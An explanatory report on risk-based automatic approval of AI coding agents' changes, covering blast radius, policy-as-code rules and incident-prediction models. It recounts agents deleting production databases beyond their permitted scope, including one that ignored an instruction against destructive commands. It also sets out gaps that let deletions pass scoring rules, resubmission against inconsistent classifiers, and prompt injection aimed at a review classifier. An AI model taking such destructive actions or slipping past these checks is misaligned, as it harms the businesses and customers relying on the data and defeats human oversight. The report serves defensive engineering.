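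PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. In April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the deletion of live data. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups stored with it were gone.

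The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment histories and emails. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway, the company hosting the database, later recovered the rest of the data.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's response to Crane's complaint that Railway's tokens could not be limited. He says narrower tokens existed, but accepts that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. He also says that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

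In effect, the approved class was "work in staging", which did not account for everything the token allowed the agent to do. It would also have been easy to misjudge whether the action could be undone, because anyone who checked Railway's website would have concluded that deletions were reversible. That was true for people using the website but not for the agent.

The agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless asked. When Crane asked why it had run one anyway, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but the incident shows that a written instruction is a weak limit on harm. Removing the agent's permission to run such commands is a much stronger limit.

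Calling an environment "staging" limits harm only if the credentials available there can't reach anything else. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production data while working in development. Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer whose agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the lost data.

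### Eight typical changes

The table at the end of this section sorts eight common agent changes by blast radius alone, so a company would still have to consider how likely each is to fail before deciding how to approve it. No published standard sets these classes, although Vercel's categories agree with several of them. The right class for a particular change can also depend on details that are not in its name.

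A patch-level update to a dependency, which is outside code that a program uses, is supposed to contain only small fixes. The agent may change a single digit, say from version 4.2.1 to 4.2.2, but the new code could run in every service the company has. A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. Adding a feature behind a switched-off flag affects almost nobody, which Vercel's rules take into account, but turning the flag on for everyone can affect every user at once.

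A database migration changes how a database is organised. Adding an empty optional column is usually easy to undo, but removing a column destroys its data. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables. The post comes from Prisma, which makes database tools. Prisma's software used to offer to reset a database, deleting all its data, when the database's structure no longer matched the recorded one. The software no longer offers this, and it now blocks the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents.

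Rehearsing a migration on a copy of the database can reveal much of the harm it would do. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes tests in which leading AI models, acting alone, broke live database clusters 13 times. PostgresAI then had one AI draft and rehearse each change on a copy, another review it, and a fixed program carry it out. This blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones. PostgresAI sells database services, so it has an interest in the result. Letting through one harmful change in 13 is also too many for a company with a single copy of its data.

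| Agent change | Blast radius | Deciding factor | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation edit | Low | No running system depends on the text | Higher if customers copy commands from it, or if agents follow it as instructions |
| Test addition | Low | The test runs only before release | Higher if it uses live credentials, or if the agent also weakens existing tests |
| Patch-level dependency update | Medium | How many services load the outside code | Higher if the code handles logins or payments; lower if one internal tool uses it |
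| Feature flag | Low while off | How many users get the feature at once | Medium if engineers turn it on in stages; high if they turn it on for everyone |
| Configuration value | Medium | How fast the value spreads | High if it reaches every machine at once; low if it affects one test system |
| Database migration | High | Whether anyone can recover the old data | Medium if it only adds something and has worked on a full copy |
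| Access-rule change | High | What people and programs can newly reach or see | Medium if it only removes access that nobody has used for a long time |
| Resource deletion | High | Whether the deletion can be undone by the route the agent uses | Low for a temporary resource with no live data, if the agent's credentials reach nothing else |

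## How does policy as code approve a change without a person?

Policy as code means writing approval rules as a program that runs on every proposed change. A tool first lists what the change would do. The program then checks the list against the rules and approves the change, refuses it or passes it to a person. The same list always gets the same result, which helps when the agent's work varies from run to run. But the rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. Under one published set of example rules, an agent could delete a company's main database without adding to the risk score.

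### From the agent's proposal to the change record

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to add four servers before a sale. The shop describes its systems in Terraform files, so the agent edits those files and submits the edit as a pull request, which does not yet change the live system.

Terraform compares the edited files with what already exists and produces a plan, which lists every resource (such as a server, database or access role) that it would create, update or delete. It can write the plan in JSON, which programs can read easily. Checking the plan avoids some of the unpredictability that makes agents hard to pre-approve. Two agents might write different files, but if both plans only add the same four servers, both get the same result when checked against the rules.

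A rule engine then evaluates the plan. A popular one is Open Policy Agent (OPA), which uses rules written in a language called Rego. OPA is separate from the system requesting the decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a company can use it for more than Terraform. A typical data access rule, according to the same work, covers the user, the device and the resource but has no field for the action. That is a serious gap with agents, since a trusted agent on an approved machine can still delete the wrong thing. A Terraform plan supplies the missing information because it names the action for each resource.

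env0 is a commercial service that runs Terraform and similar tools. Its *Approval Policies* defines four results that a rule can return. "Allow" lets the deployment go ahead, "warn" lets it go ahead with a warning, "pending" holds it until a person approves, and "deny" cancels it. If the rules return several results, env0 applies the strictest. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, describes a simpler arrangement in *deployment_auto_approve*. A plan that fails the check goes to a person, along with a written reason. One of the examples approves a plan only if it contains no changes.

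The pipeline must run the same plan that passed the check. Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply that exact plan later. If the pipeline makes a new plan after the check, it may include edits the agent made in between, which were never checked against the rules.

The last step is to create the change record. According to Atlassian, Jira Service Management, a product for handling IT requests, can create a change request automatically from the pipeline and fill in the change details, affected services, risk score and approvers. Because the product's built-in rule approves anything marked "Standard", the pipeline should set that mark from the rule engine's result and never let the agent set it. The record should also include the plan and the version of the rules, so an investigator can rerun the check after an outage.

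Atlassian also describes a version in which the product creates the request "once code is deployed". The record is still useful to investigators, but the approval comes too late to stop a bad change. An organisation that wants its rules to do that has to run them before deployment.

### The Open Policy Agent scoring example

Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* tutorial shows how to approve routine infrastructure changes automatically. Its policy gives points for operations on two types of resource, single servers and auto-scaling groups (sets of identical servers that grow and shrink with demand).

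| | Create | Modify | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Auto-scaling group | 10 | 1 | 100 |

The policy adds up the points for the whole plan. It approves the plan if the total is below 30 and the plan doesn't touch any access rules, which AWS calls IAM (identity and access management). Otherwise it returns "false". The tutorial leaves each organisation to decide whether "false" means asking a person or rejecting the plan.

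The limit of 30 is named "blast_radius" in the policy, although the score is only a rough measure of the harm a plan could do. Under the policy's weights, no agent can delete an auto-scaling group without a person's approval, and an agent can delete at most two servers in one plan, because a third would bring the score to exactly 30.

The table below scores three plans. The first and last come from the tutorial.

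| Plan | Calculation | Score | Automatic approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create one auto-scaling group, one server and one launch configuration | 10 + 1 + 0 | 11 | Yes |
| Replace two servers | (2 × 10) + (2 × 1) | 22 | Yes |
| Create three auto-scaling groups and one server | (3 × 10) + 1 | 31 | No |

A launch configuration, which holds the settings for the servers that a group starts, has no weight and adds nothing to the score. Replacing a server adds 11 points because Terraform lists it as both a deletion and a creation. The third plan would still fail without its single server, because its score would be 30 and must be below 30. The limit applies to each plan separately, so an agent that can divide its work among several plans could stay under it.

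The tutorial uses one limit for everybody but suggests varying it by user in practice. A company could allow its engineers 30 points and its agents 15. Each agent would need its own account, because an agent using an engineer's login would get the engineer's limit. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, passes OPA the name of the user who started a run, as HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* shows.

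### What the score leaves out

The policy adds points only for the resource types in its table of weights. The table omits "aws_db_instance", Terraform's name for a managed database on AWS, so a plan that deletes the shop's customer database scores 0 and the policy approves it. Networks and file stores have no weight either. When an agent wiped out Alexey Grigorev's course platform, it deleted a network and a database, neither of which would have added points.

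The fix is to give databases a weight of, say, 100 and also add them to the policy's separate list of resource types to count. If they are missing from that list, the engine has no count to multiply by the weight, so it leaves them out of the sum without reporting an error. Anyone reading the weights would think that the policy protected databases, but deleting one would still score 0. A test with a sample plan would reveal the mistake, and being able to run such tests is one of the main reasons for writing rules as code.

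The ban on access changes has a similar fault. It matches only resources whose type is exactly "aws_iam", but Terraform's real type names are longer, such as "aws_iam_role" in HashiCorp's *Invalid inline policy causes aws_iam_role to not be tracked*. Datadog's *IAM role policy passrole allows all* uses another, "aws_iam_role_policy", to show how one overly broad permission can let an attacker take on a highly privileged role. A plan that adds this permission would get past the ban and score 0. Matching every name that begins with "aws_iam" would fix most of the problem, although some other resources, such as the policy on a file store, also control access.

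The tutorial has to be simple, and it teaches Rego well, but its policy has gaps that would remain if a team copied it into a live pipeline.

A safer default is to approve a plan only if the policy has a weight for every type of resource that the plan changes, and to send all other plans to a person. This takes a few extra lines of Rego. The rule must skip resources that Terraform lists as "no-op", meaning unchanged, or every plan in a project with a database would need a reviewer. Reviewers would see more plans at first, but the company would need to decide about each new type only once.

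At WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large websites, a bot approves a pull request only if every change in it falls into a known safe category, such as changes to white space (*Auto approvals*, 2021).

Many rule systems have the opposite default. In HCP Terraform, an OPA rule returns a list of violations, and an empty list counts as a pass. This is reasonable for a prohibition, such as HashiCorp's example ban on opening a network to the whole internet. It becomes dangerous if a company treats "no violations" as permission, because a plan can avoid every prohibition by doing something nobody had considered.

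Deletions are especially easy to miss. HashiCorp's newest rule framework, Terraform policy, checks rules about resources when Terraform creates or updates them, but checks deletions only if the rule's author specifies it, according to HashiCorp's *Policy Configuration Reference*. A careful set of rules for the shop's database could still let an agent delete it.

The score also doesn't account for the size of a change. Any modification to an auto-scaling group adds 1 point, while deleting the group adds 100. An agent could therefore shut down every server in the group by setting its maximum size to zero, and the change would add only 1 point. Creating a group of 400 servers adds the same 10 points as creating a group of four. The policy also doesn't distinguish the live system from a test copy, though a team could add that. HashiCorp's automatic approval rules can refer to the name of the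 deployment, such as "production".

### What a plan cannot show

A policy can't check facts that are missing from the plan, however well its weights are chosen. Open Policy Agent's documentation warns that some values don't exist until Terraform makes the change. The first plan in its tutorial lists as unknown both whether the new server will have a public internet address and what that address will be. A rule that refuses only servers marked as public would let this one through. To be safe, the rule would have to treat "unknown" as a reason to ask a person.

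Terraform policy can check such values only after Terraform has made the change, and a member of the team then has to fix any violation by hand, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform policy*. This might be acceptable for a server that was briefly open to the internet, but it would be useless for a deletion.

Even a complete plan lists operations but not what happens when people use the system. Suppose the online shop has four servers, each of which opens 100 connections to a database that accepts 500. The agent proposes four more servers, which score 4 points, and the policy approves them. The eight servers together then try to open 800 connections, and customers can't place orders during the sale. The plan was correct, but it listed no change to the database. Similarly, in Cloudflare's 2025 outage, a small permission change broke a program that nobody had touched.

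HashiCorp has tried to widen what rules can check. Its *Introducing tfpolicy*, which announces the public beta of Terraform policy, describes rules that cover relations between resources or look up outside information, such as a list of approved server images. The shop could perhaps write a rule that compares the number of servers with the database's limit, but somebody would first have to know that the limit mattered, and most teams learn about such limits from an outage.

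Sometimes there is no usable plan. An earlier version of env0 supplied an empty plan for every tool except Terraform and Pulumi, a similar product, so a rule that counted deletions would have found none for the other tools. env0 now supplies plans for more tools, but the problem remains for any tool without a preview. *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of AI-written repairs to Terraform files, recommends requiring a plan for every repair that affects access or networks, and rejecting any repair that can't produce one. The same rule would make sense for deletions.

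### Enforcement levels

A company also has to decide what happens when a plan fails a rule. Sentinel, HashiCorp's older rule language, keeps this decision separate from the rule, so the same rule can give a warning on a test system and block changes on the live one. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* defines three settings.

If a Sentinel rule allows releases only during business hours and an agent tries to make one at 3 a.m., the result depends on the rule's enforcement level. At "advisory", the release goes ahead and Sentinel shows or logs a warning. At "soft mandatory", the release stops unless somebody overrides the rule, and the record shows who did. At "hard mandatory", the release stops, and the only way around the rule is to remove it. An advisory rule is of little use with agents unless somebody reads the warnings, and an agent working overnight could produce hundreds.

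HCP Terraform supports three rule frameworks, which use similar terms for different things. This table follows HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform*, with the defaults from HashiCorp's reference pages.

| When a plan fails the rule | Sentinel | Terraform policy | OPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change goes ahead with a warning | Advisory (default) | Advisory | Advisory |
| An authorised person can override the rule | Soft mandatory | Mandatory overridable | Mandatory |
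| Nobody can override the rule | Hard mandatory | Mandatory (default) | Not available |

Nobody can override a "mandatory" rule in Terraform policy, but in OPA anyone with the right permission can. If a rule's author doesn't set an enforcement level, Sentinel only warns about a change that breaks the rule, whereas Terraform policy blocks it.

Hard mandatory rules in Sentinel can sometimes be overridden. HCP Terraform has a setting that lets authorised users override any failure in a set of rules, whatever the level of each rule. A company that relies on an absolute ban therefore needs to check this setting as well as the rule. It also needs to make sure that its agents' accounts don't have permission to override, because an agent with that permission could treat nearly every rule as advisory.

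Sentinel is stricter when a rule can't run than when a change fails a rule. If a rule can't run, for example because of a typing error, the change stops and nobody can override the result, even at the soft mandatory level, according to HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies*. This is the right default for automatic approval, because otherwise a typing error in the rule about databases would switch off the protection.

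For agents, a limit such as 30 points seems to suit the overridable level, because a person can check whether a plan that scores 31 is harmless. A ban on deleting customer data seems better suited to the absolute level.

### Fixed rules and AI classifiers

To apply a fixed rule, a program needs a list of the change's effects. Terraform provides one for infrastructure, but nothing equally complete exists for ordinary code. A program can list the files a pull request changes, but a rule that detects a mistake in a discount calculation is much harder to write. Some companies therefore ask a language model to read the change and classify its risk.

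Fixed rules give more consistent verdicts than language models do. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models changed their verdict about 13% to 14% of the time when they judged the same question repeatedly at a normal temperature. At a temperature of zero, the rates were still 2.8% and 7.9%, and one question had a rate of 50%. Both models are far behind today's, so current rates may well be lower, although some newer models don't accept a lower temperature.

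Inconsistency matters more with agents because they can easily try again. If a classifier wrongly passes a particular risky change one time in 20, and each attempt is independent, an agent that submits it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting it through. The agent may do this without trying to cheat, by resubmitting its work until the checks pass, as agents commonly do with failed tests. A company can prevent this by keeping the strictest verdict that a change has received. A fixed rule doesn't have this problem because it gives the same plan the same verdict every time.

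A fixed rule that contains an error repeats the same mistake in every similar case. One of HashiCorp's example rules is supposed to limit databases to 128 GB, but the code rejects any database that is not exactly 128 GB. It would block every 64 GB database until somebody corrected one line.

A fixed rule's result is also easier to explain, since "score 31, limit 30" is the actual reason for it, though only the people who chose the limit can explain why it is 30. A classifier can give a fuller account. Vercel requires its model to quote lines from the change and give a rationale before choosing a label, and a reviewer can check the quotes against the code. Vercel reports that 52% of approvals had no documentation when human review was compulsory, so even an imperfect rationale improves on the usual record. But the rationale may not be what determined the label.

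Adams and colleagues explain that Meta's fixed checks work on file paths, thresholds and other facts about a diff, and can't determine what the code does. The AI classifier reads the code itself, so it can assess changes that these checks can't. It accepts a diff only if every change falls into a safe category, such as formatting or added logging, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, such as a logic error or an exposed password, the diff goes to a person.

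The paper also says the AI reviewer lets RADAR approve large but trivial changes that fixed checks might flag as risky. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that a diff must pass every layer. Perhaps Meta can use looser fixed checks because the AI reviewer comes after them. One part of the company has in effect removed the risk-score limit for diffs from bots and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

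Some companies write fixed criteria but let an AI apply them. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes the policy at Ona, which sells AI coding tools. A pull request counts as low-risk only if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't touch database migrations, infrastructure or pipeline settings, login and permission logic, audit logging or monitoring, or protobuf files, which define the format of messages between programs. An AI agent checks each criterion and posts its reasoning, and if the change fails any of them, it goes to a person. Authors may not classify their own changes. A simple program would count lines more reliably than an AI, but deciding whether a change affects login logic is harder, because the relevant code may be in a file with an unrelated name.

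Vercel uses a model to classify pull requests, but its two fixed rules, on protected files and on pull requests with 100 or more files, take effect whatever the model concludes. The main reason is that an author can influence the model through text in the pull request, which can't change a file count. A pull request might contain a comment such as "this file only affects colours", or hidden text addressed to the classifier, a technique known as prompt injection. Vercel removes invisible characters, gives the model no tools and accepts only two labels from it. It still calls the classification probabilistic, and cites research in which attackers got past 12 published defences between 71% and 100% of the time.

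If the model fails or returns an invalid response, the pull request goes to a person. Vercel calls this "fail-open", though most security engineers would call it failing closed, since the change isn't approved automatically.

Vercel says that, at worst, a successful attack would get one low-risk pull request approved automatically. This seems too optimistic, because an attacker would have more reason to get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk. The fixed rules would stop that change only if it touched a protected file or at least 100 files. Automatic approval of a one-line change to payment code in an unprotected file would depend entirely on the model.

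## How well can models predict which changes are risky?

Models that learn from past incidents rank changes by risk much better than chance, but they miss some harmful ones. In a 2024 test at Meta, the best model put 88.5% of the incident-causing changes in the riskier half. At Amazon's Prime Video, about one in 90 of the changes that a good classifier let through would have caused an incident. These models predict whether a change will cause an incident, but not how bad it will be. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model trained on people's changes works on agents' changes.

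### Learning from past incidents

To train a risk model, a company collects old changes and labels each one by whether it caused an incident. A program then looks for features that are more common among the harmful changes, such as editing a file that has broken before, and combines them into a score for new changes. Researchers call this just-in-time defect prediction because the model scores each change when somebody submits it.

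The score is only as good as the labels that mark which past changes caused problems. At Meta, experts review every serious incident and identify what triggered it, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024). Public software projects rarely keep such records. Researchers commonly use an algorithm called SZZ instead, which starts from a bug fix and traces it back to the change that probably introduced the bug (*KG-Commit*, 2026). SZZ finds many more examples, but it can count a misspelt menu item as much as an outage. It also has no faulty line to trace back when a fix only adds a missing check.

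Incidents are rare, which makes them hard to predict. Of the 855,282 changes that Abreu and colleagues used for training, 1,981 (0.23%) had caused an incident. A model that labeled every change safe would be right 99.77% of the time but would catch none of the harmful ones. To keep their models from learning to do this, the researchers resampled the training data to hold five harmless changes for every harmful one. They kept the natural proportions in the test data and used later changes for testing than for training, because a company would use the model to predict the risk of future changes.

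Smaller companies also have few incidents to learn from. At Meta's rate, a company that merges 2,000 changes a month would collect about 55 examples a year, and some of those would involve code it had since replaced.

### Recall and precision

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, ten of which will cause incidents. Its model flags 50 changes as risky, including eight of those ten. Recall is the share of harmful changes that the model flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are harmful, here 8 out of 50, or 16%. Researchers often combine the two into a single score, F1, which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.27 out of 1.

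A team that wants to approve changes automatically also needs to know how many of the 950 unflagged changes are harmful. Here two are, or about 0.2%, compared with 1% of all changes. The model has cut the risk by about four-fifths, but this requires 50 reviews, 42 of which find nothing. Low precision wastes reviewers' time and may teach them to ignore the warnings, while low recall lets harmful changes through without review.

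### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta first developed the Diff Risk Score, which RADAR now uses, for code freezes such as the one during the Christmas shopping season. Before that, it held back changes to the parts of the code that experts had listed as most important. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) tested this method on past data in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*. The experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents, while holding back the same number at random would have caught about 27%. A statistical model of each change would have caught 60.8%. This suggests that other companies' lists of protected files may also miss many risky changes, although Meta's experts may have chosen files for how much damage a failure there would do, which the comparison didn't count.

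Abreu and colleagues compared several language models with a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. The regression used about a dozen features, including the number of files changed, earlier incidents in those files and the experience of the change's author. These features contained almost no information about what the new code did, so the regression could flag a change that only added a comment if the same file had been involved in an earlier incident.

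The language models could read the code, but at first they did worse than the regression. They overtook it only after the researchers trained them further on past changes labelled as harmful or harmless. The researchers had also trained the best one on Meta's earlier code changes. They trained it to answer with a single digit, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and used the probability it gave each digit as the risk score.

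This table shows the share of incident-causing changes that each method caught.

| Share of changes held back | At random | Logistic regression | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The last row matters most for automatic approval, because a company would automatically approve the safest changes and send the rest to people. The test covered 181,052 changes and 305 incidents, or about one incident per 590 changes. If Meta had approved the half that the best model rated safest, about 35 of the incidents would have been in that half. That is one per 2,600 changes, less than a quarter of the average rate. Reading the code helped less in identifying the safest half than in identifying the riskiest 5%.

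*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the score ran on a much larger model, Llama3-70B. Meta now optimises the score for goals such as catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes, according to Adams and colleagues, who don't describe a test behind that figure. Even at that level, if two changes in a thousand cause incidents, only about one flagged change in 80 would cause one.

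Engineers who see that many false alarms want to know why the model flagged their work. Liu and colleagues tried highlighting the parts of a change that the model gave most weight to. In about 54% of cases, the top two blocks included the lines that had caused the outage, and reviewers had to read only about a quarter of the changed lines. In the rest, the highlighting would have pointed reviewers to the wrong place.

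Meta counted 19 uses for the score in August 2025, and Adams and colleagues reported about 20 in 2026. These uses include choosing which late fixes are safe to add to a mobile release and deciding which code to tidy first. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Meta gave the riskiest 5% of changes an extra reviewer. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk limit rose by 9.56%, and reviewing took only 0.45% longer. A lower score doesn't prove that fewer incidents followed.

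RADAR instead uses the score to find the changes ranked as safest, where the model's mistakes can do more harm. If the score were only used to add reviewers, a harmful change that the model missed would still get ordinary review, but when the score helps to remove the reviewer, that change can go through without review.

The score also covers only code. Meta said that configuration changes were another large cause of its incidents, but its separate models for them were at an earlier stage in 2025. An agent that edits settings would therefore need a different model, and the outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare suggest that this model would be at least as important as the one for code.

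### Prime Video's classifier

Prime Video has a similar problem with freezes, because it blocks all changes during big live sports broadcasts. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the changes that Prime Video could safely allow. They used the reports that Amazon's engineers must write after an incident to trace each incident to the change responsible. They combined the resulting 149 risky changes with 2,831 others so that about 5% were risky, the rate they had found in the company's records.

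The researchers described each change with 28 features, such as how many lines it added, how deeply its conditions were nested, and how often it broke coding style rules. They left out the author's history, partly for privacy and partly so that the method would work on new projects. They then trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to separate the risky changes from the rest. The model reached a recall of 0.788, a precision of 0.926 and an F1 of 0.846.

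The researchers also asked language models to judge the changes directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.261, when given the change, the 28 features and six labelled examples. Newer models would probably do better, since the older Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.216 on the same test.

The size of a change was a weak predictor. F1 fell to 0.565 with only size features, such as lines added and files changed, compared with 0.809 with only features describing the code's structure. Leaving out the size features made no real difference. Several of the companies described earlier set a size limit, such as Vercel's 100 files. These limits may still be worth having because large changes are harder to check, but a small change isn't necessarily safe.

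The structural features included file length and complexity, so the model might partly have learned to recognise files that often cause trouble. The test method would have helped it do this. The researchers divided the changes into ten random groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, so the model could be trained on one change to a file and tested on another change to the same file. It could also be trained on a change made in December and tested on one made the previous March. Kurup and colleagues plan a test in date order and have not yet used the model on live decisions. With only 149 risky changes, the scores also varied noticeably from group to group.

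If the results hold, 50 out of 1,000 changes would be harmful. The classifier would catch 39 of them and flag three harmless ones by mistake. Automatic approval would let through 957 changes, of which about 11 (1.1%) would be harmful. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

| Of 1,000 changes, 50 of them harmful | Sent to a person | Harmful changes let through | Harmful share of those let through |
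|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| XGBoost | 43 | 10.6 | 1.1% |
| Random forest (a similar method) | 51 | 8.5 | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples | 248 | 11.1 | 1.5% |

XGBoost's F1 is more than three times the language model's, but the two let through a similar share of harmful changes because their recall is almost the same. The language model reaches that recall by sending six times as many changes to people for review, which takes more of their time but is not dangerous. The random forest has a lower F1 than XGBoost (0.815) but would still be the safer choice, so a company that picks a model for automatic approval by F1 could easily pick the wrong one.

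An incident rate of 1.1% is high for changes that nobody reads. A team that approved 500 such changes a day could expect five or six incidents a day. Kurup and colleagues don't propose automatic approval, since they built the classifier to help people choose which changes to review.

The true rate might be higher still. The labels come from changes that reached the live service, presumably after a colleague had reviewed them, so the data leaves out changes that reviewers rejected. If the classifier replaced the reviewers, it would also have to score changes like those, which it wasn't trained on. Meta's model has the same gap. This is a good reason to keep another check on changes that a risk score lets through, as RADAR does with its AI reviewer.

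The precision figure also may not hold at another company, because precision depends on how common harmful changes are. At Meta, about 0.2% of changes cause incidents. If the same classifier were used there and were just as good at telling harmful changes from harmless ones, it would catch 158 of the 200 harmful changes in every 100,000 but wrongly flag about 330 others. Its precision would drop from 93% to about 32%.

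### Language models as classifiers

Meta's AI reviewer and Vercel's classifier apply written criteria and don't learn from a company's own incidents, so a company can start using a similar tool without years of incident records.

Besides formatting and the other safe signs mentioned earlier, Meta's reviewer looks for added tests, updated comments and tidying that doesn't change what the code does. It also counts large structural changes, slower performance and high estimated review effort as signs of risk. Adams and colleagues don't say how often changes that reach the required confidence of 8 out of 10 turn out to be harmful, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much protection that threshold gives.

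Language models' confidence estimates can be unstable. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four models how likely proposed fixes to public software were to fail their tests. In one version of the prompt, wrongly approving a fix was as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and in the other it was ten times as bad. This difference should affect only the decision to approve a fix, but the models' estimates for the same fixes moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

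Much of that was ordinary variation, since the estimates also moved when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The movement beyond that was between 2 and 7 points, and for one of the models it might have been zero. The ordinary variation is still a concern, because a swing of about ten points between attempts could turn a confidence of 7 into an 8. One model also often repeated the limit in the prompt. In one set of 80 cases it gave exactly that number 37 times, and it never did so when the prompt left the number out.

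When a wrong approval counted ten times as much, all four models approved so many bad fixes that rejecting everything would have scored better. Half of the fixes in the study were bad, far more than a company would see among routine changes, so the models would do less damage in practice. Still, the study supports having the prompt ask only for the risk and a separate program compare the answer with the limit. Adams and colleagues don't say whether Meta's prompt mentions the 8.

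Vercel asks Google's Gemini for a label, "high" or "low", instead of a confidence figure. Gemini writes the label after the quotes and the rationale. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so if the label came first, the explanation would tend to justify whatever label the model had chosen.

Vercel says it tuned the classifier to favour false "high" labels over false "low" ones. The classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. These figures show that it detects sensitive subjects, but they don't measure recall in the sense used above, because most changes to security code are harmless and some changes to other code cause incidents.

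### Low risk by default

Vercel sensibly treats a change as low-risk unless the model finds evidence of risk in the code. A model told to look for danger can nearly always come up with some, so without this rule it might send many harmless changes, such as colour changes, to a person. Requiring the model to quote the code also stops it from flagging a harmless change because of an alarming title.

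Models can miss risks because the evidence is often outside the changed lines. Suppose a theatre's website waits two seconds before emailing a ticket, to give the bank time to refuse a card, and an agent removes the wait to make the page faster. The changed lines don't mention payments, so the model finds nothing risky to quote and labels the change low-risk. People whose cards are refused then receive tickets without paying.

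Meta's rule makes the opposite assumption, that a change needs a human reviewer unless it fits a known safe category. Removing a wait is not formatting, documentation or dead code, so it should go to a human reviewer. But the rule may be looser in practice, because Adams and colleagues also say that when a change alters how a program behaves, the AI reviewer judges whether it is correct and low-risk enough to go ahead. An AI reviewer that sees only the theatre's code might well approve removing the wait.

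For changes made by agents, Meta's assumption seems better, for the same reason that a policy program should send unfamiliar types of resource to a person. It requires more reviews, but a company could limit the number by prompting the model for evidence of safety as well as risk. Vercel's own example comes close to this, because the model's output includes a line that sets a colour and an explanation that the change affects only the theme, which is a positive reason to call it low-risk. A rule could require such a reason for every "low" label and send changes without one to a person.

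Even with a careful prompt, a model can miss a defect that it could avoid if told about it. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 cases in which developers had merged a change and later had to fix a defect it caused. They gave the original tasks to 11 models. The models completed the tasks about 61% of the time, but did so without the defect only 15% of the time on average, and 24.5% at best. When the researchers described the defect, the success rate rose to 91%.

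The test is deliberately hard, since the human developer missed the defect in every case. It also measures how models write code rather than how they review someone else's. But popular code-review instructions did not improve the results, and a classifier that reads an agent's change may well overlook the same things the agent did.

### The size of the harm

Meta's and Prime Video's labels record only whether a change caused an incident. A change that slowed one page for ten minutes would get the same label as one that deleted every customer's records. A company that uses a risk score based on such labels therefore needs a separate limit on blast radius.

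A company could in principle train a model to predict severity, but it would have even fewer examples to learn from. If one in 20 of the 305 incidents in Meta's test had been disastrous, the researchers would have had about 15 to work with. Agents cause serious incidents. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rated nearly 60% of 547 reported coding-agent incidents as high or critical severity, although people are more likely to report bad incidents than trivial ones.

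Vercel's categories do take harm into account, because they treat changes to payments and security as high risk however likely a mistake is. That makes them closer to the protected lists described earlier than to a prediction.

### Do the models work on changes made by agents?

Meta trained the 2024 models on changes from January 2022 to May 2023, when very few agents were submitting code. Kurup and colleagues argue, but did not test, that their features would still apply to AI-generated code because the features describe the change regardless of who wrote it.

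Features that predict risk in people's changes can still be computed for an agent's changes, but they might no longer predict risk well. Meta's regression counted how many changes the author had landed before, which is a reasonable sign of experience in a person. An agent's account might have landed thousands of changes and still be editing this part of the code for the first time. Mockus and colleagues found that the number of reviewers was one of the three most important features in their model, and a change that skips review has no reviewers. Breaches of coding style may reveal a hurried human author, but an agent can keep fixing its code until the style checker finds no errors. A short test plan may be a warning sign in a person's change, while agents easily write long ones.

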